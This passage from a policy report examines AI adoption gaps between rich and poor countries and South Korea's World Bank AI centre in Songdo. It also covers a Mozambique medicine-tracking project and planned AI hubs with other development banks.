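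| Multinationals' subsidiaries that use AI | United States: 37% | Thailand and China: 13–17% |

By the traffic measure, an internet user in a high-income country is about five times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a lower-middle-income country, and about 35 times as likely as one in a low-income country. But the survey found that small firms in the six developing countries have nearly caught up with American ones.

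The two sources cover different people. Registered firms with five or more workers are already unusual in Nigeria or Kenya, and none of the six developing countries is in the low-income group. The survey also counts a shop that has used a chatbot for a few advertisements the same as one that uses it all day. The American sample had only 392 firms, small and large together, which gives a margin of error of at least four percentage points, so the five-point gap between small firms could be much bigger or could hardly exist.

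The traffic data are old for such a fast-moving field, and they leave out ChatGPT's rivals, such as DeepSeek, and people who reach AI through another company's service on WhatsApp. The regional update includes newer Microsoft data on individual use, up to early 2026. Use had risen in ten developing economies in East Asia and the Pacific but remained below the level of advanced economies.

The traffic figures understate the gap in one respect, because they leave out people who are offline. Suppose nine in ten people are online in rich countries and one in four in the poorest. Then about 22 per cent of all people in rich countries use ChatGPT, compared with less than 0.2 per cent in the poorest, and the ratio rises from 35 to well over 100. A government that promises to exclude no one should use the ratio that includes people who are offline.

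The Bank also points out that more than half the users of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025 lived in developing countries. Those countries, however, have more than four-fifths of the world's people. Low-income countries receive less than 1 per cent of AI traffic, according to Patchamuthu's figures.

### What $20 a month costs

The standard paid version of a leading chatbot costs about $20 a month, or $240 a year. Average income is about $600 a year in Mozambique and $36,000 in South Korea, so the subscription costs about 40 per cent of an average income in Mozambique and 0.7 per cent in South Korea. It would have to cost about $1,200 a month to take up 40 per cent of an average South Korean income.

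Most Mozambicans earn less than the average, and many families eat part of what they grow, so they have even less cash than in the example. Low local prices for food and rent do not reduce a bill set in dollars. Most people still could not afford a cheaper plan, since even $5 a month would be a tenth of the average income.

Free versions of AI software are very important in poor countries. Users still have to pay for the phone, the data and the electricity, but not for the software. The company that provides it decides how much free use to allow and how good the free model is, and can change both without asking anyone.

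Open-weight models give their users more control. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers it has learned, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and train it further on local data. A ministry of agriculture could adapt one to its own crops and languages without paying for each question, and the developer could not take the copy back. Competition from these models also pushes down the price of closed ones. Processing a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) with a model as capable as the first ChatGPT cost about $20 in late 2022 and $0.07 two years later.

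Some useful AI services are already cheap and work on basic phones. In Ghana, pupils do maths by text message with Rori, an AI tutor. Two half-hour sessions a week for eight months produced nearly a year's worth of learning, at about $5 per pupil.

The Bank worries that companies will stop releasing open models. By its figures, the open share of newly released "notable" models fell from 56 per cent in 2020 to about 40 per cent in 2025, and Meta, once the best-known American supporter of open models, launched Muse Spark as a closed model. The falling share matters less than the gap between the best open and closed models, because a single good open model can serve every country. That gap is particularly important in fields such as fraud detection and cyber-defence, where attackers will use the newest models.

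### Dependence on a few suppliers

To make heavy use of even an open model, a country needs either its own data centre, with chips designed or made by a handful of foreign companies, or a cloud service, which is usually American or Chinese. The World Bank lists 17 leading publicly traded AI companies, and all but four have their headquarters in the United States or China. One of the four, the Dutch company ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine costs at least $220 million.

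This gives governments as well as companies power over other countries' AI, because a government that controls a key layer can decide who gets it. Buying from several suppliers reduces the risk, but the parts may not work well together, and each may be subject to the rules of the country it comes from. Building everything at home is too expensive for nearly every country. As a compromise, the Bank proposes that countries combine open models with computing centres shared with their neighbours.

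Two of the four exceptions, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean companies that specialise in memory chips. The World Bank's regional update reports that AI innovation in East Asia is shifting from Japan to China and South Korea. South Korea can therefore be an alternative supplier of part of what poorer countries need. But it cannot end their dependence on the United States, because it relies on American processors itself, including the Nvidia chips that run the free service for its own citizens.

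Success in chips has also made South Korea's economy lopsided. According to *세계은행, AI로 동아시아·태평양國 올해 성장률 4.5%로 상향* (윤, 2026), the Bank noted in October that Samsung and SK Hynix make up 43 per cent of the value of the country's main stock index. Few developing countries could follow this route, and the Bank advises most of them not to try. It recommends that they adopt existing tools, adapt them to local needs, and leave building frontier models for later, if ever. Choi, the Bank economist who described the Songdo centre's work, acknowledges that South Korea's policy centres on "Big AI", but she thinks it still holds valuable lessons for poorer countries. The useful lessons are more likely to come from South Korea's schools, broadband and online government than from its chip plants.

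### Catching up or falling behind

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, said in the bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) that "AI has thrown developing economies a lifeline, and they should seize it". He argues that poor countries have too few doctors, teachers and farm advisers, and that training more takes a generation. If AI lets a nurse do part of a specialist's work, it helps most where specialists are rarest. In Bangladesh, for example, AI imaging let clinics screen nearly 40 per cent more patients a day for a complication of diabetes.

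AI has spread faster than earlier technologies. Poorer countries took up the steam engine about 80 years after rich ones, electricity after 40, and computers and the internet after 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

Existing jobs are also at less risk in poorer countries. The Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. The technology could make workers more productive in 16.2 per cent of jobs in the poorer group, not far below the 18.7 per cent in the richer one. These estimates are based on the tasks workers perform and do not account for whether they have a computer.

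The Asian Development Bank expects advanced economies to capture most of the early gains from AI because they have better infrastructure and more computing power. The World Bank projects that, on current trends, AI will raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones. It attributes about two-thirds of the difference to slower adoption in developing economies.

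In the most optimistic scenario in the World Development Report, AI raises potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain, from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent in developing ones. Both groups grow faster, but the developing countries' lead in growth shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. If those rates lasted, developing economies would take about 56 years to double in size relative to advanced ones, instead of about 25. AI can therefore be Gill's lifeline for people in poor countries and still make their catch-up much slower, because it helps people in rich countries even more.

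Evidence from individual firms also gives some reason for pessimism. A WhatsApp assistant gave small businesses in Kenya advice on stock, customers and marketing, but it helped only those that were already doing well, because they were better at choosing which advice to follow. In China, firms that were already highly productive gained the most. If AI mostly benefits those who are already capable, giving everyone access will not be enough to reduce inequality.

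AI's effect on developing countries' trade is less clear. One large freelance platform reported that work outsourced to these countries fell by 39 per cent in 2025, mostly in tasks that AI can do. Other studies have found no effect, or an increase in outsourcing because AI makes the workers more productive. Developing countries also supply about half the world's exports of products that go into AI systems. The Bank raised its 2026 growth forecast for developing East Asia and the Pacific to 4.5 per cent largely because of such exports, according to Xinhua's *世界银行上调东亚和太平洋地区今年经济增速预测* (2026). Carlos Felipe Jaramillo, the Bank's vice president for the region, said the challenge now was to build on this strength in making AI goods so that AI is also widely used there.

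Pessimists have the stronger argument about relative incomes for now, but mainly because adoption is slow, which governments can change. Optimists can point to good trials, but few show results on a national scale. In health care, only 0.2 per cent of articles on the use of AI measure its effect on patients or on the quality and efficiency of care.

Developing countries may also differ too much for a single answer to cover them all. Viet Nam, Malaysia and Thailand sell hardware to the AI industry, and the Bank raised its forecasts for all three in October. It cut the forecast for the Pacific islands, which have little to sell to that industry and pay heavily for imported energy. ChatGPT use is also uneven, with similar levels in the two middle-income groups but much lower levels in low-income countries. By June 2026, more than half of high-income countries had published a national AI strategy,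 but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so.

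## The World Bank centre in Songdo and its first project

The World Bank's digital and AI centre in Songdo is further along than anything else Lee Hyoung-il named in his speech. It has an office, a few staff and access to a fund. By October 2026 the fund had approved a first project, which extends a medicine-tracking system from Mozambique to neighbouring countries. The project does not involve chatbots and probably needs little compute. Patients can benefit from it without owning a phone or being able to read, so it could help people whom a free AI service would miss.

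### What the centre does

South Korea and the World Bank announced plans to set up the centre in December 2024. The World Bank's *Sharing the Republic of Korea's digital transformation with the world* (2024) justifies it by citing digital technology's role in South Korea's rise from poverty. The centre opened on 1 December 2025 with a ceremony at a Seoul hotel. About 100 guests attended, including people from some 80 South Korean public bodies and companies, according to the finance ministry's release on the opening. The World Bank's brochure lists the office on the 37th floor of a tower in Songdo.

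The World Bank's launch announcement, *New Korea-based Center to Promote Innovation, Job Creation and Inclusive Digital Growth* (2025), lists three areas of work for the centre: digital and data infrastructure, online public services, and a digital economy with openings for women and young people. AI is meant to be part of all three. The centre opened as the Global Digital Knowledge Center. By May 2026, when the Bank's Jieun Choi presented its progress, "AI" had been added to its name, but the three areas were the same.

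The finance ministry calls the centre the only digital think tank inside the World Bank and expects it to incubate all the Bank's digital and AI projects. Choi put the staffing target at eight, and the centre was still hiring in May. The Bank works in more than 100 countries, so such a small office has to choose a few of them and rely on other people for much of the work.

Many of those people work for the South Korean state. Choi's list of partners includes the finance and science ministries, the national AI committee, and agencies for the IT industry (NIPA), the information society (NIA), internet security (KISA) and privacy (PIPC). If a government wants to set up a data-protection office, for instance, the centre can bring in officials who already run one. Private companies take part through partnerships and an "AI solution depository", which presumably introduces the firms in it to the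 Bank's clients.

The centre mainly advises governments early on, while they are still deciding what to build. It carries out research, recommends policies and attaches experts to the Bank's programmes in particular countries. Advice costs little at that stage and can change a great deal, because a health ministry that has not yet signed a contract can still redesign its system. But the effect of the advice is hard to evaluate, because even if the project goes well, nobody can be sure that the ministry would have chosen worse without help.

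For 2026, the centre planned the Seoul summit, a cybersecurity academy with KISA in July and an AI academy in October. The World Bank also ran a hackathon for "small AI" at the summit. South Korea is well suited to offering such courses because its agencies have people who have done the work. How much the courses help depends on what participants can do when they get home. For example, an official who learns to test AI systems but has no authority to reject one will not use the skill much.

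### How the money moves

South Korea pays into a trust fund at the World Bank, and the centre invites proposals for grants. Choi describes innovation grants and implementation grants, both tied to projects that the Bank is already lending to or preparing to lend to. She says the grants are open across the Bank's regions and subject departments, such as health or farming, which suggests that most applicants are the Bank's own project teams. The call for innovation grants was open in May 2026.

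Suppose a health ministry is negotiating a $60 million World Bank loan to rebuild its medicine warehouses. A South Korean grant of $600,000, one per cent of the loan amount, could pay for a trial of tracking software in two provinces. The government would not have to repay the grant, so the country would not have borrowed money for the trial if it failed. If the trial worked, the ministry could write a national version into the loan, and the grant may then have changed how the ministry spends a good part of it.

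This is a sensible way to use a small fund, because many development pilots end when their grant runs out, and a loan lets this one continue. But when the loan ends, the ministry has to pay for scanners, software licences, repairs and labels out of its own budget. At one US cent a label, a country that hands out 100 million packs a year would spend $1 million a year on labels alone.

Neither the World Bank's launch announcement nor Choi's presentation gives the size of the fund, the number of years South Korea has committed to or the number of grants approved. 서 of Financial News describes the medicine project as the fund's first approval since the centre's founding, so the fund may have approved others before then.

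South Korea put $488 million into an older fund, the Korea–World Bank Partnership Facility, over the ten financial years to 2023, or almost $49 million a year, according to the World Bank. That facility covers South Korea's development experience in general, so a fund for digital projects alone is likely to be much smaller.

### The Mozambique system

Lee stopped at the centre's stand before the summit's opening ceremony to look at the medicine project. Mozambique built a tracking system with a South Korean company's technology. Under the project, neighbouring countries are to adopt the system, and developers are to add AI that detects abnormal transactions and improves demand forecasts.

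서 does not identify the company, the neighbouring countries or the budget. Mozambique borders Tanzania, Malawi, Zambia, Zimbabwe, South Africa and Eswatini. South Africa is an unlikely candidate because the Korean title describes the project as East African. South Africa has also begun to set its own rules for product codes and data sharing, in SAHPRA's *Guideline on Traceability of Health Products* (2025).

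Mozambique wanted tracking mainly to stop theft. In May 2025, while visiting a hospital in Tete province, the health minister, Ussene Isse, promised an electronic system and said that any health worker caught stealing medicines would be expelled from the service. On 30 July, President Daniel Chapo announced that a national tracking system was starting that day. According to the news site Club of Mozambique, Chapo promised a seal that would follow each medicine "from manufacture to the patient" and said it would help combat theft, smuggling and counterfeiting.

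More than a year later, on 14 September 2026, the health ministry held a second launch, this time of a tracking seal for the national health service. allAfrica's *Traceability Seals to Curb Medicine Theft Introduced* (2026) reports that Isse presented it at the central medical stores in Maputo as a $35 million shipment of medicines and supplies arrived, half of it paid for through the World Bank. The second launch suggests that public clinics had made little use of the seals until then.

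Neither Club of Mozambique nor allAfrica names a supplier or mentions South Korea. The system is probably the one Lee saw at the stand, since a country has little reason to run two national tracking systems for the same medicines. If so, the fund approved expanding it to other countries when Mozambique's health service had barely begun to use it.

It is also unclear which loan the grant supports. The Bank does lend for health in Mozambique. In June 2025, for example, it approved a project to keep health services running in emergencies, as part of a regional programme for eastern and southern Africa (World Bank, 2025). A system meant to work across borders would fit such a programme, but 서 does not connect the two.

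### From a code to a shared record

Tracking starts with a code on each pack, usually a small square barcode. In a full system the code contains a product number, a batch number, an expiry date and a serial number that no other pack has. Without the serial number, all the packs in a batch of 50,000 would carry the same code, and a thief could sell a few hundred of them without leaving a visible gap in the records.

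The codes for most medicines used in Africa have to be added on other continents. Chapo said in July 2025 that about 90 per cent of the medicines and health products used in Africa come from elsewhere, according to AIM's *Africa excessively dependent on imported medicines says Chapo* (2025). Many packs already have usable codes. *Trade Therapy*, a World Bank book on trade in medical goods, reports that every medicine made in India carries a standard barcode. European countries use the data, but nobody tried to track the same products when they arrived in Africa.

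Mozambique could use manufacturers' codes or add its own seals at the border. Manufacturers' codes cover the journey from the factory and cost the importing country little, but they don't help with products that lack them. Officials at a port can seal every product, but they could put a genuine seal on a fake they failed to detect. It is unclear from the Mozambican reports who attaches the seals.

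Next, workers scan the code whenever the medicine changes hands, for example when it goes from the central stores to a provincial warehouse and then to a clinic. If the system links 200 packs to the code on their carton, a worker can record all 200 with one scan. Once someone opens the carton, workers must scan each pack individually.

The last scan, when a nurse or pharmacist gives the medicine to a patient, is the most valuable and the easiest to skip, especially when 60 people are waiting. Without it, the records still list the pack as on the shelf, and a manager cannot tell whether a patient received the medicine or someone stole it.

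A shared record stores the pack, place and time of every scan. Brazil's health regulator says in *Relatório fase experimental e validação do SNCM* (2019) that the purpose is to be able to check at any moment whether a pack is legitimate. An inspector who scans a pack can find out whether the manufacturer issued its number, whether a pharmacist has already dispensed it, and where it should be.

Jornal Notícias' *Cinco farmácias encerradas por violar normas sanitárias* (2026) reports that the Mozambican authorities closed five pharmacies in June 2026 over violations that included selling expired medicines and medicines reserved for the public health service. With working seals, an inspector could see from the code that a pack had expired, or that the central stores had sent it to a particular hospital, so the police would know where to start asking questions.

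Some countries only verify medicine packs instead of tracking them fully. A presentation by the USAID Global Health Supply Chain Program (2024) describes verification as checking a pack against a list of genuine codes, without needing its whole history. This is cheaper because workers can skip the scans in between. It is good at catching invented codes, and copied ones when the same number turns up twice. But it doesn't show which warehouse lost the medicine, and Mozambique's ministers talk most about theft from public stores.

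### Why the neighbours matter

Chapo overstated what the system could do when he claimed in 2025 that it would register even a smuggled medicine in Mozambique and show its location. A printed code transmits nothing, so the record can only show where someone last scanned the pack. If smugglers take a carton from Mozambique to Malawi and nobody there scans it, the record will not show the move.

This is the best argument for extending the system. If pharmacists in Malawi scanned their stock and the two countries shared data, a pack stolen in Mozambique could set off an alert when it reached a shop in Malawi. The countries would need codes that both systems can read and an agreement on who may see the data. They could use different software if each product followed common standards. International groups have worked on such standards for years, and TechNet-21's *Verification and Traceability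 Initiative* describes one effort that includes the Nigerian and Rwandan regulators, several large donors and the World Bank. The South Korean project would be most useful if it fitted into that work, because a country could then change supplier later without replacing its codes.

Mozambique's neighbours also differ in how ready they are to track medicines, which requires a regulator that knows which products it has authorised. In August 2026 Mozambique became the tenth African country to reach the third of the World Health Organization's four levels for medicines regulators, which means a stable and well-functioning system, according to allAfrica's *Mozambique Achieves Who Ml3 for 'Having Well-Functioning Regulatory System'* (2026). South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe had already reached that level, but Malawi, Zambia and Eswatini had not. Countries with weaker regulators probably have more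 bad medicine to detect, and will find it harder to run the system.

### What AI would add

Ordinary software can do much of the checking without AI, such as flagging a code that appears in two towns on the same day. Machine learning is more useful for patterns that are hard to write as rules. For example, a clinic might order more malaria treatment each month while its number of malaria patients stays flat, or cartons on one route might lose a few packs each only when a particular depot handles them. An AI system can learn what is normal for each clinic and season, then flag the exceptions.

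Most exceptions will be innocent, though. Suppose a country records 100,000 transfers a month and 100 of them involve theft. An AI system that catches 90 per cent of the thefts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest transfers would produce 90 correct alerts and 1,998 false ones. Inspectors would have to check about 23 alerts to find each theft. If they have time for 200 alerts a month, they would find about nine thefts, unless the system ranked the alerts well. The ministry would do better to set the system to flag only as many transfers as its inspectors can check, even if that means missing more thefts.

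Forecasting may prove the more valuable part, because it could help honest clinics as well as catch dishonest ones. A clinic that runs out of a medicine may now order too little the next time. For example, a clinic that normally hands out ten courses of malaria treatment a day might have none left for the last ten days of a month. Its records would show 200 courses, and if it ordered 200 for the following month, it would run out again. A better forecast would be based on the 20 days when the clinic had stock, which gives 300 courses for the full month. It should also allow for the rainy season and for the weeks a delivery takes.

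Simple arithmetic would correct that mistake. AI becomes useful when there are thousands of clinics, hundreds of medicines, and demand that changes with the weather or an outbreak. The model can only learn from scans that people made, so in the first year or two its forecasts would be weakest for the clinics with the worst records, which may well be the ones that run out of medicine most often.

Forecasting cannot prevent shortages if the country cannot pay for the medicine. A week after the September launch, Chapo announced that the new shipment was going out to every province to try to end chronic shortages, as allAfrica's *Chapo Announces Nationwide Distribution Medicine* (2026) reports. The ministry had called the same shipment a partial delivery. Tracking can direct scarce stock to where people need it most and reduce how much expires, which gets more use out of the same money, but the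 government would still need to find another $35 million.

### The evidence so far

The case for tracking is good in principle, but there is little evidence of how well it works in Mozambique. In the report of the September launch, Isse gave no figures for theft, fakes or shortages before and after the system began. Fily Sissoko, the World Bank's representative, was careful about what the system could do, saying that "technology is only transformative when institutions use it."

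Mozambique's main published figures are about enforcement. A spokesman for the national medicines regulator, ANARME, told the news agency Lusa that it had seized more than 50 million pharmaceutical products in one year and closed two importing companies, in a report carried by Club of Mozambique. The seizure figure includes supplements and medical devices, and it depends on how hard inspectors look. It is a poor measure of success because, if tracking helps inspectors find more stolen stock, seizures will rise at first even as theft falls.

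A better measure is the share of medicines that fail a test. GS1's *Laying foundations to fight substandard and falsified medicines* (2022) cites a 2013 national study in Ethiopia, which found that 7.8 per cent of medicines were substandard, meaning that they did not meet quality standards. GS1 sets the barcode standards, so it has an interest in showing a problem that barcodes can solve. The Ethiopian figure dates from before any tracking system could have affected it, and it measures poor quality rather than fraud. Codes are much better at exposing falsified medicines, where the seller deliberately misrepresents what the medicine is or where it came from.

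Africa has only brief experience with full tracking. *Trade Therapy*, published after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, cited research from 2021 in stating that no country in sub-Saharan Africa had a functioning system. By then, about 25 African governments had endorsed tracking as a goal. Officials in Mozambique and its neighbours therefore have few mature African systems to copy, which makes it more important to measure the results of this one.

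The project offers a good chance to do so, because no country can equip all its clinics at once. Suppose a ministry chose 200 clinics and randomly picked 100 to get the system a year before the rest. If the number of days a year without a key medicine fell from 60 to 40 in the first group and from 60 to 55 in the second, researchers could attribute 15 of the 20 days' improvement to the system and the other five to something else, such as a large shipment. They could also buy medicines in the areas served by both groups and test them in a laboratory. Without such a comparison, the September shipment alone could make tracking look like a success.

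### What tracking cannot detect

A code identifies a pack but does not show the condition of the tablets inside, so the packs in ANARME's 2026 suspensions could all have had valid codes. On 30 June 2026, Jornal Notícias' *Suspensos lotes de medicamentos por falhas de qualidade* (2026) reported that the regulator had suspended several batches of medicines over quality problems. An editorial in Jornal Notícias (2026) three days later said the affected products included aspirin and a combination of iron and folic acid whose appearance, smell or taste had changed. Jornal Notícias' *Mais fármacos retirados do mercado por anomalias* (2026) reports that in August the regulator suspended every batch of one methyldopa product, a treatment for high blood pressure.

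Finding such faults takes laboratories and inspectors. Mozambique has monitored the quality of its medicines with outside help since 2011, according to USP PQM's *Protecting Patients from Poor-Quality Medicines in Mozambique*. Once a laboratory finds a bad batch, tracking lets officials look up which clinics have it and call them, instead of relying on a notice sent to the whole country.

The system also cannot check products that have no code. In August 2026 ANARME seized unlabelled medicines and unidentified liquids from a private clinic in Maputo, where staff had reportedly been giving them to patients. Officials could not tell who had made the products or how they had got there, according to allAfrica's *Anarme Seizes Unspecified Quantity of Unlabeled Medicine* (2026). If every legal medicine has a seal, a missing one is grounds for suspicion, but an inspector still has to visit or a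 patient has to know to look for it.

Informal trade is a bigger gap. Most of the 50 million seized products came from unauthorised sellers, including market stalls. These sellers are already breaking the law, so they will not scan their stock. If tracking makes the legal supply chain safer but clinics still run out of medicine, patients will keep buying from unauthorised sellers.

The other weak point is that the system relies on workers to scan honestly. A clinic worker can steal a pack by recording it as dispensed to a patient who never came. The records will balance, and the AI may detect the theft only if the worker does this often enough to stand out. Isse seemed aware of this in September, when he told head nurses and clinical directors to check stock by hand at shift changes, down to single pairs of gloves.

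### A billion people by 2030

Lee linked these efforts to the World Bank's goal of giving a billion people digital access and opportunity by 2030. He did not explain in his reported remarks how the Bank counts these people, and the medicine project shows how much the total depends on the counting method.

If the count includes only people who gain an internet connection, the project adds almost nobody. If it includes people who use a new digital service, it adds the nurses, pharmacists and warehouse workers who scan packs, perhaps thousands in each country. If it includes everyone whose clinic uses the system, Mozambique alone could add most of its roughly 35 million people, although many of them would not know the system existed. The word "access" best fits the first way of counting, while "opportunity" could also cover the other two.

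The broad rule has some merit. A mother who finds malaria medicine in stock has gained more from technology than a man who gets a phone signal but cannot afford a phone. But a total that counts both people would not show how many are still offline. It could also count the same person twice, once for a broadband project and again for a health project, unless the Bank removes duplicates.

Separating out the centre's contribution is harder still. If the project in the earlier example, with a $600,000 grant alongside a $60 million loan, reached five million people, the Bank could credit the grant with all of them, since it helped to reach each one. It could instead credit the grant in proportion to its share of the funding, which would give it about 50,000 people. Both numbers would be defensible, but neither would measure what the grant changed. The grant's effect might be close to zero if the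 ministry would have bought a tracking system anyway, but if the trial persuaded the ministry to buy one, the grant could deserve credit for most of the benefit from tracking. To find out, the Bank would have to record what the ministry was planning before the grant arrived.

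## The AI centres planned with five other development banks

The government wants the Songdo centre to be the first of six. The Korea Herald names only one of the six banks, the World Bank, in its account of Lee Hyoung-il's speech. The other five appear to be the Asian, Inter-American and African development banks, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) and the Central American Bank for Economic Integration (CABEI).

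This list is an inference from two events. According to Digital Today, five banks took part in the ceremony in Seoul on 21 May 2026 where the government declared its vision for a Global AI Hub: the World Bank, the Asian and Inter-American Development Banks, the EBRD and CABEI. The sixth, the African Development Bank, was not among them, but in September it signed a letter of intent with the finance ministry for its own AI hub. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is a less likely candidate. When Lee's predecessor, Koo Yun-cheol, met its president in April, he asked for more South Korean staff, and the press accounts mention no AI centre.

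The two events may also explain why Science Minister Bae spoke of only five banks on 19 October, the day before Lee spoke of six. Bae mentioned the five banks together with nine international organisations, the same line-up as at the May ceremony. He was probably counting the members of the UN-agency hub, while Lee was counting the banks that his own ministry deals with.

The five planned centres are at very different stages:

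| Bank | Steps so far | Location | Purpose | South Korean money | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian Development Bank | Memorandum, 3 May 2026; trust fund agreement, 11 November 2026 | South Korea | Build AI into development projects and strengthen AI skills in developing countries | Trust fund, amount unclear | Funding agreed, opening date unclear |
| Inter-American Development Bank | Letter of intent, 27 October 2025; memorandum, mid-April 2026 | South Korea, possibly Seoul | Apply Korean technology to Latin American needs, such as farming and energy | Share of $20 million in new grants | Office due by 2027 |
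| African Development Bank | Letter of intent, 9 September 2026 | South Korea | Help African countries develop, adopt and finance AI | Public and private funds, amount unclear | Letter of intent |
| EBRD | Joined the May 2026 declaration; talks on a hub | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Apparently still in talks |
| CABEI | Joined the May 2026 declaration | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The Asian Development Bank's centre is the furthest along. Koo signed a memorandum for a Center for AI Innovation and Development during the bank's annual meeting in Samarkand, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Koo Yooncheol Signs MOU with ADB to Establish AI Innovation Center* (2026). Six months later, the two sides signed a trust fund agreement in Seoul. 오 (2026), in *韓·ADB, AI 신탁기금 공여 협정...한국 들어설 AI센터 운영 지원*, reports that the fund will support the centre's operations and AI projects in developing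 countries.

The Inter-American Development Bank has the clearest timetable. Its memorandum with Koo provides for an AI cooperation office in South Korea by 2027 (The Asia Business Daily, 2026). *IDB Group to set up AI hub in Seoul* (The Korea Times, 2025) describes the larger package that included the earlier letter of intent. South Korea would add $20 million to its grant fund at the bank, its Export-Import Bank would provide a $300 million facility for lending alongside the bank, and a South Korean guarantee would let the bank lend more. The $20 million is for technology and innovation in general, so the hub will probably get only part of it.

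South Korea owns 0.004 per cent of the Inter-American Development Bank, so its shares give it almost no say in the bank's decisions. An office staffed by South Korean experts and paid for by a South Korean fund could give it more influence over what the bank finances than its vote does.

Evidence for the EBRD's centre is thin. PulseAugur's *South Korea partners with EBRD to launch AI Hub* summarises an undated social media post, according to which Vice Finance Minister Heo Jang discussed a hub with the bank's first vice president. Heo also asked for a bigger South Korean role in the EBRD's infrastructure projects. The post describes only a discussion, although PulseAugur's headline presents it as a partnership. CABEI's part in the May declaration shows interest in the wider plan but does not establish that it has agreed to open a centre.

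### The letter with the African Development Bank

Ten days before Koo signed the African letter, President Lee had nominated Lee Hyoung-il to replace him as minister. The other signatory was Sidi Ould Tah, the African Development Bank's president, who was in Seoul for a conference of South Korean and African ministers. Representatives of 45 African governments attended the conference, whose theme was AI and digital infrastructure.

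According to the bank's release on allAfrica, *Korea, African Development Bank Sign Deal to Launch Joint Ai Hub* (2026), the Korea-Africa hub is meant to support the "responsible development, adoption and financing" of AI in Africa by bringing governments, lenders, universities and companies together on particular projects. It should also help the bank build AI into the projects it already finances, and look for infrastructure and young companies to invest in. The bank expects the hub to be in South Korea, with money from South Korean public and private institutions.

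The bank estimates that AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's output by 2035, which allAfrica's *South Korea, Africa Pledge Deeper Ai Partnership to Accelerate Continent's Digital Transformation* (2026) equates to almost a third of what the continent produces now. If African economies would otherwise grow by 4 per cent a year, they would have to grow by more than 6 per cent a year for nine years to produce that much extra. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises growth in developing economies by only 0.8 percentage points. The African bank's figure is an upper limit that depends on large investments in computing capacity, data, skills and regulation, and planners should not treat it as a forecast.

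An advisory office cannot provide much of what the bank says Africa needs. In talks with Koo the day before the signing, Ould Tah listed those needs as infrastructure, electricity, training and data, according to allAfrica's *KOAFEC 2026* (2026). A hub in South Korea can train officials and help to organise data, but power lines and data centres require loans and private investment. Ould Tah spent much of his visit asking South Korean companies to invest.

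South Korea and the bank have worked together before. Since 2006 South Korea has paid $132.82 million into a trust fund at the bank, or about $6.6 million a year. allAfrica's *Africa-Korea* (2026) reports that about $50 million of this paid for technical help and project preparation for more than 40 operations worth over $6 billion. That averages about $1.25 million of South Korean money for each $150 million operation. These figures show that the bank's staff know how to attach small grants to large projects, but not how much difference the grants made.

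Other South Korean institutions made their own agreements with the bank that week. The science university KAIST signed a letter covering three years of work on AI skills, policy research and data, according to a further allAfrica report from *KOAFEC 2026*. The National Information Society Agency signed one on joint digital projects (allAfrica, *African Development Bank and Korea's National Information Society Agency Deepen Partnership*, 2026). The Export-Import Bank replaced a 2005 agreement with one that covers finance for AI (Lee Hyo-jin, *Korea Eximbank taps Africa's AI, minerals, infrastructure markets*, 2026). The hub could coordinate all this, but it could also be left with only meetings to organise if the university does the research, the agency gives the advice and the Export-Import Bank does the lending.

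Ownership of the data and models is also an open question. Ould Tah said in Seoul that Africa did not want to keep supplying only raw materials. He was talking about minerals, but the same can happen with data. If clinics in Ghana supply medical images and a company in Seoul trains and owns the model, Ghana may end up paying for a product made from its own patients' records. The hub's project agreements will need to specify who may use the data, who owns the model, and whether local engineers can change it.

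Before the hub can open, the two sides have to agree on how much funding it will get, choose a site, decide how many people will work there and who employs them, and settle the office's legal status in South Korea. The Inter-American bank took almost six months to get from a letter of intent to a memorandum, and the Asian bank took six months to get from a memorandum to a funding agreement. At that pace, the African hub would have its funding around September 2027. The partners plan to review progress within two years of the letter, so they might have less than a year of the hub's work to review.

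### Why put the centres together

In April Koo told the World Bank's president that the idea was to gather the AI and digital offices of UN bodies and development banks in South Korea. A month later he argued that linking the banks' hub, which brings finance, with the UN agencies' planned hub would help tools move from first request to trial and then wider use.

The simplest benefit is shared expertise. The Songdo centre has a target of eight staff, which is too few for a full-time specialist in each of privacy, cybersecurity, health data and African languages. If two cybersecurity experts could serve all six centres, the banks would not have to hire one for each, and could use the other four posts for fields in which no single centre could justify a specialist.

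The banks also share many borrowers. Honduras can borrow from the World Bank, the Inter-American bank and CABEI, and Uzbekistan from the World Bank, the Asian bank and the EBRD. Without coordination, three banks might each pay for a different AI system in the same government, and the systems might not be able to exchange records. Staff who work side by side are more likely to notice this problem early. The banks could also finance projects jointly. The medicine-tracking system from Mozambique is an obvious candidate, because both the World Bank and the African Development Bank lend to Mozambique and its neighbours.

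South Korean companies would benefit too. A small firm with a good tool for reading X-rays cannot easily keep in touch with banks in Manila, Washington, Abidjan, London and Tegucigalpa, but it could easily visit their centres in Seoul. A government official told The Asia Business Daily that the Inter-American hub should help Korean AI companies take part in that bank's projects. Borrowing governments would meet suppliers they might not otherwise find, but a hub in South Korea will mostly introduce them to South Korean ones, and the best tool for a Kenyan clinic may come from India or Kenya.

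This assumes that the centres will be close together, which is far from settled. The World Bank's is in Songdo, The Korea Times put the Inter-American one in Seoul, and most of the agreements specify only the country. Officials have also been loose about what counts as near. In May 2023 the Asian Development Bank and South Korea agreed to set up a climate technology hub. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea and ADB Establish Climate Network Hub in Seoul* reports that the planners cited the benefits of being near other climate bodies, including the Green Climate Fund. They chose Seoul, although the fund is in Songdo, a long commute away.

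### Far from the borrowers

The most obvious objection is distance. When it is nine in the morning in Seoul, it is midnight in Abidjan and six in the evening of the previous day in Tegucigalpa. Staff working ordinary office hours in South Korea would never overlap with colleagues in Côte d'Ivoire or Honduras. The Asian bank does not present this problem, since Manila is only an hour behind Seoul.

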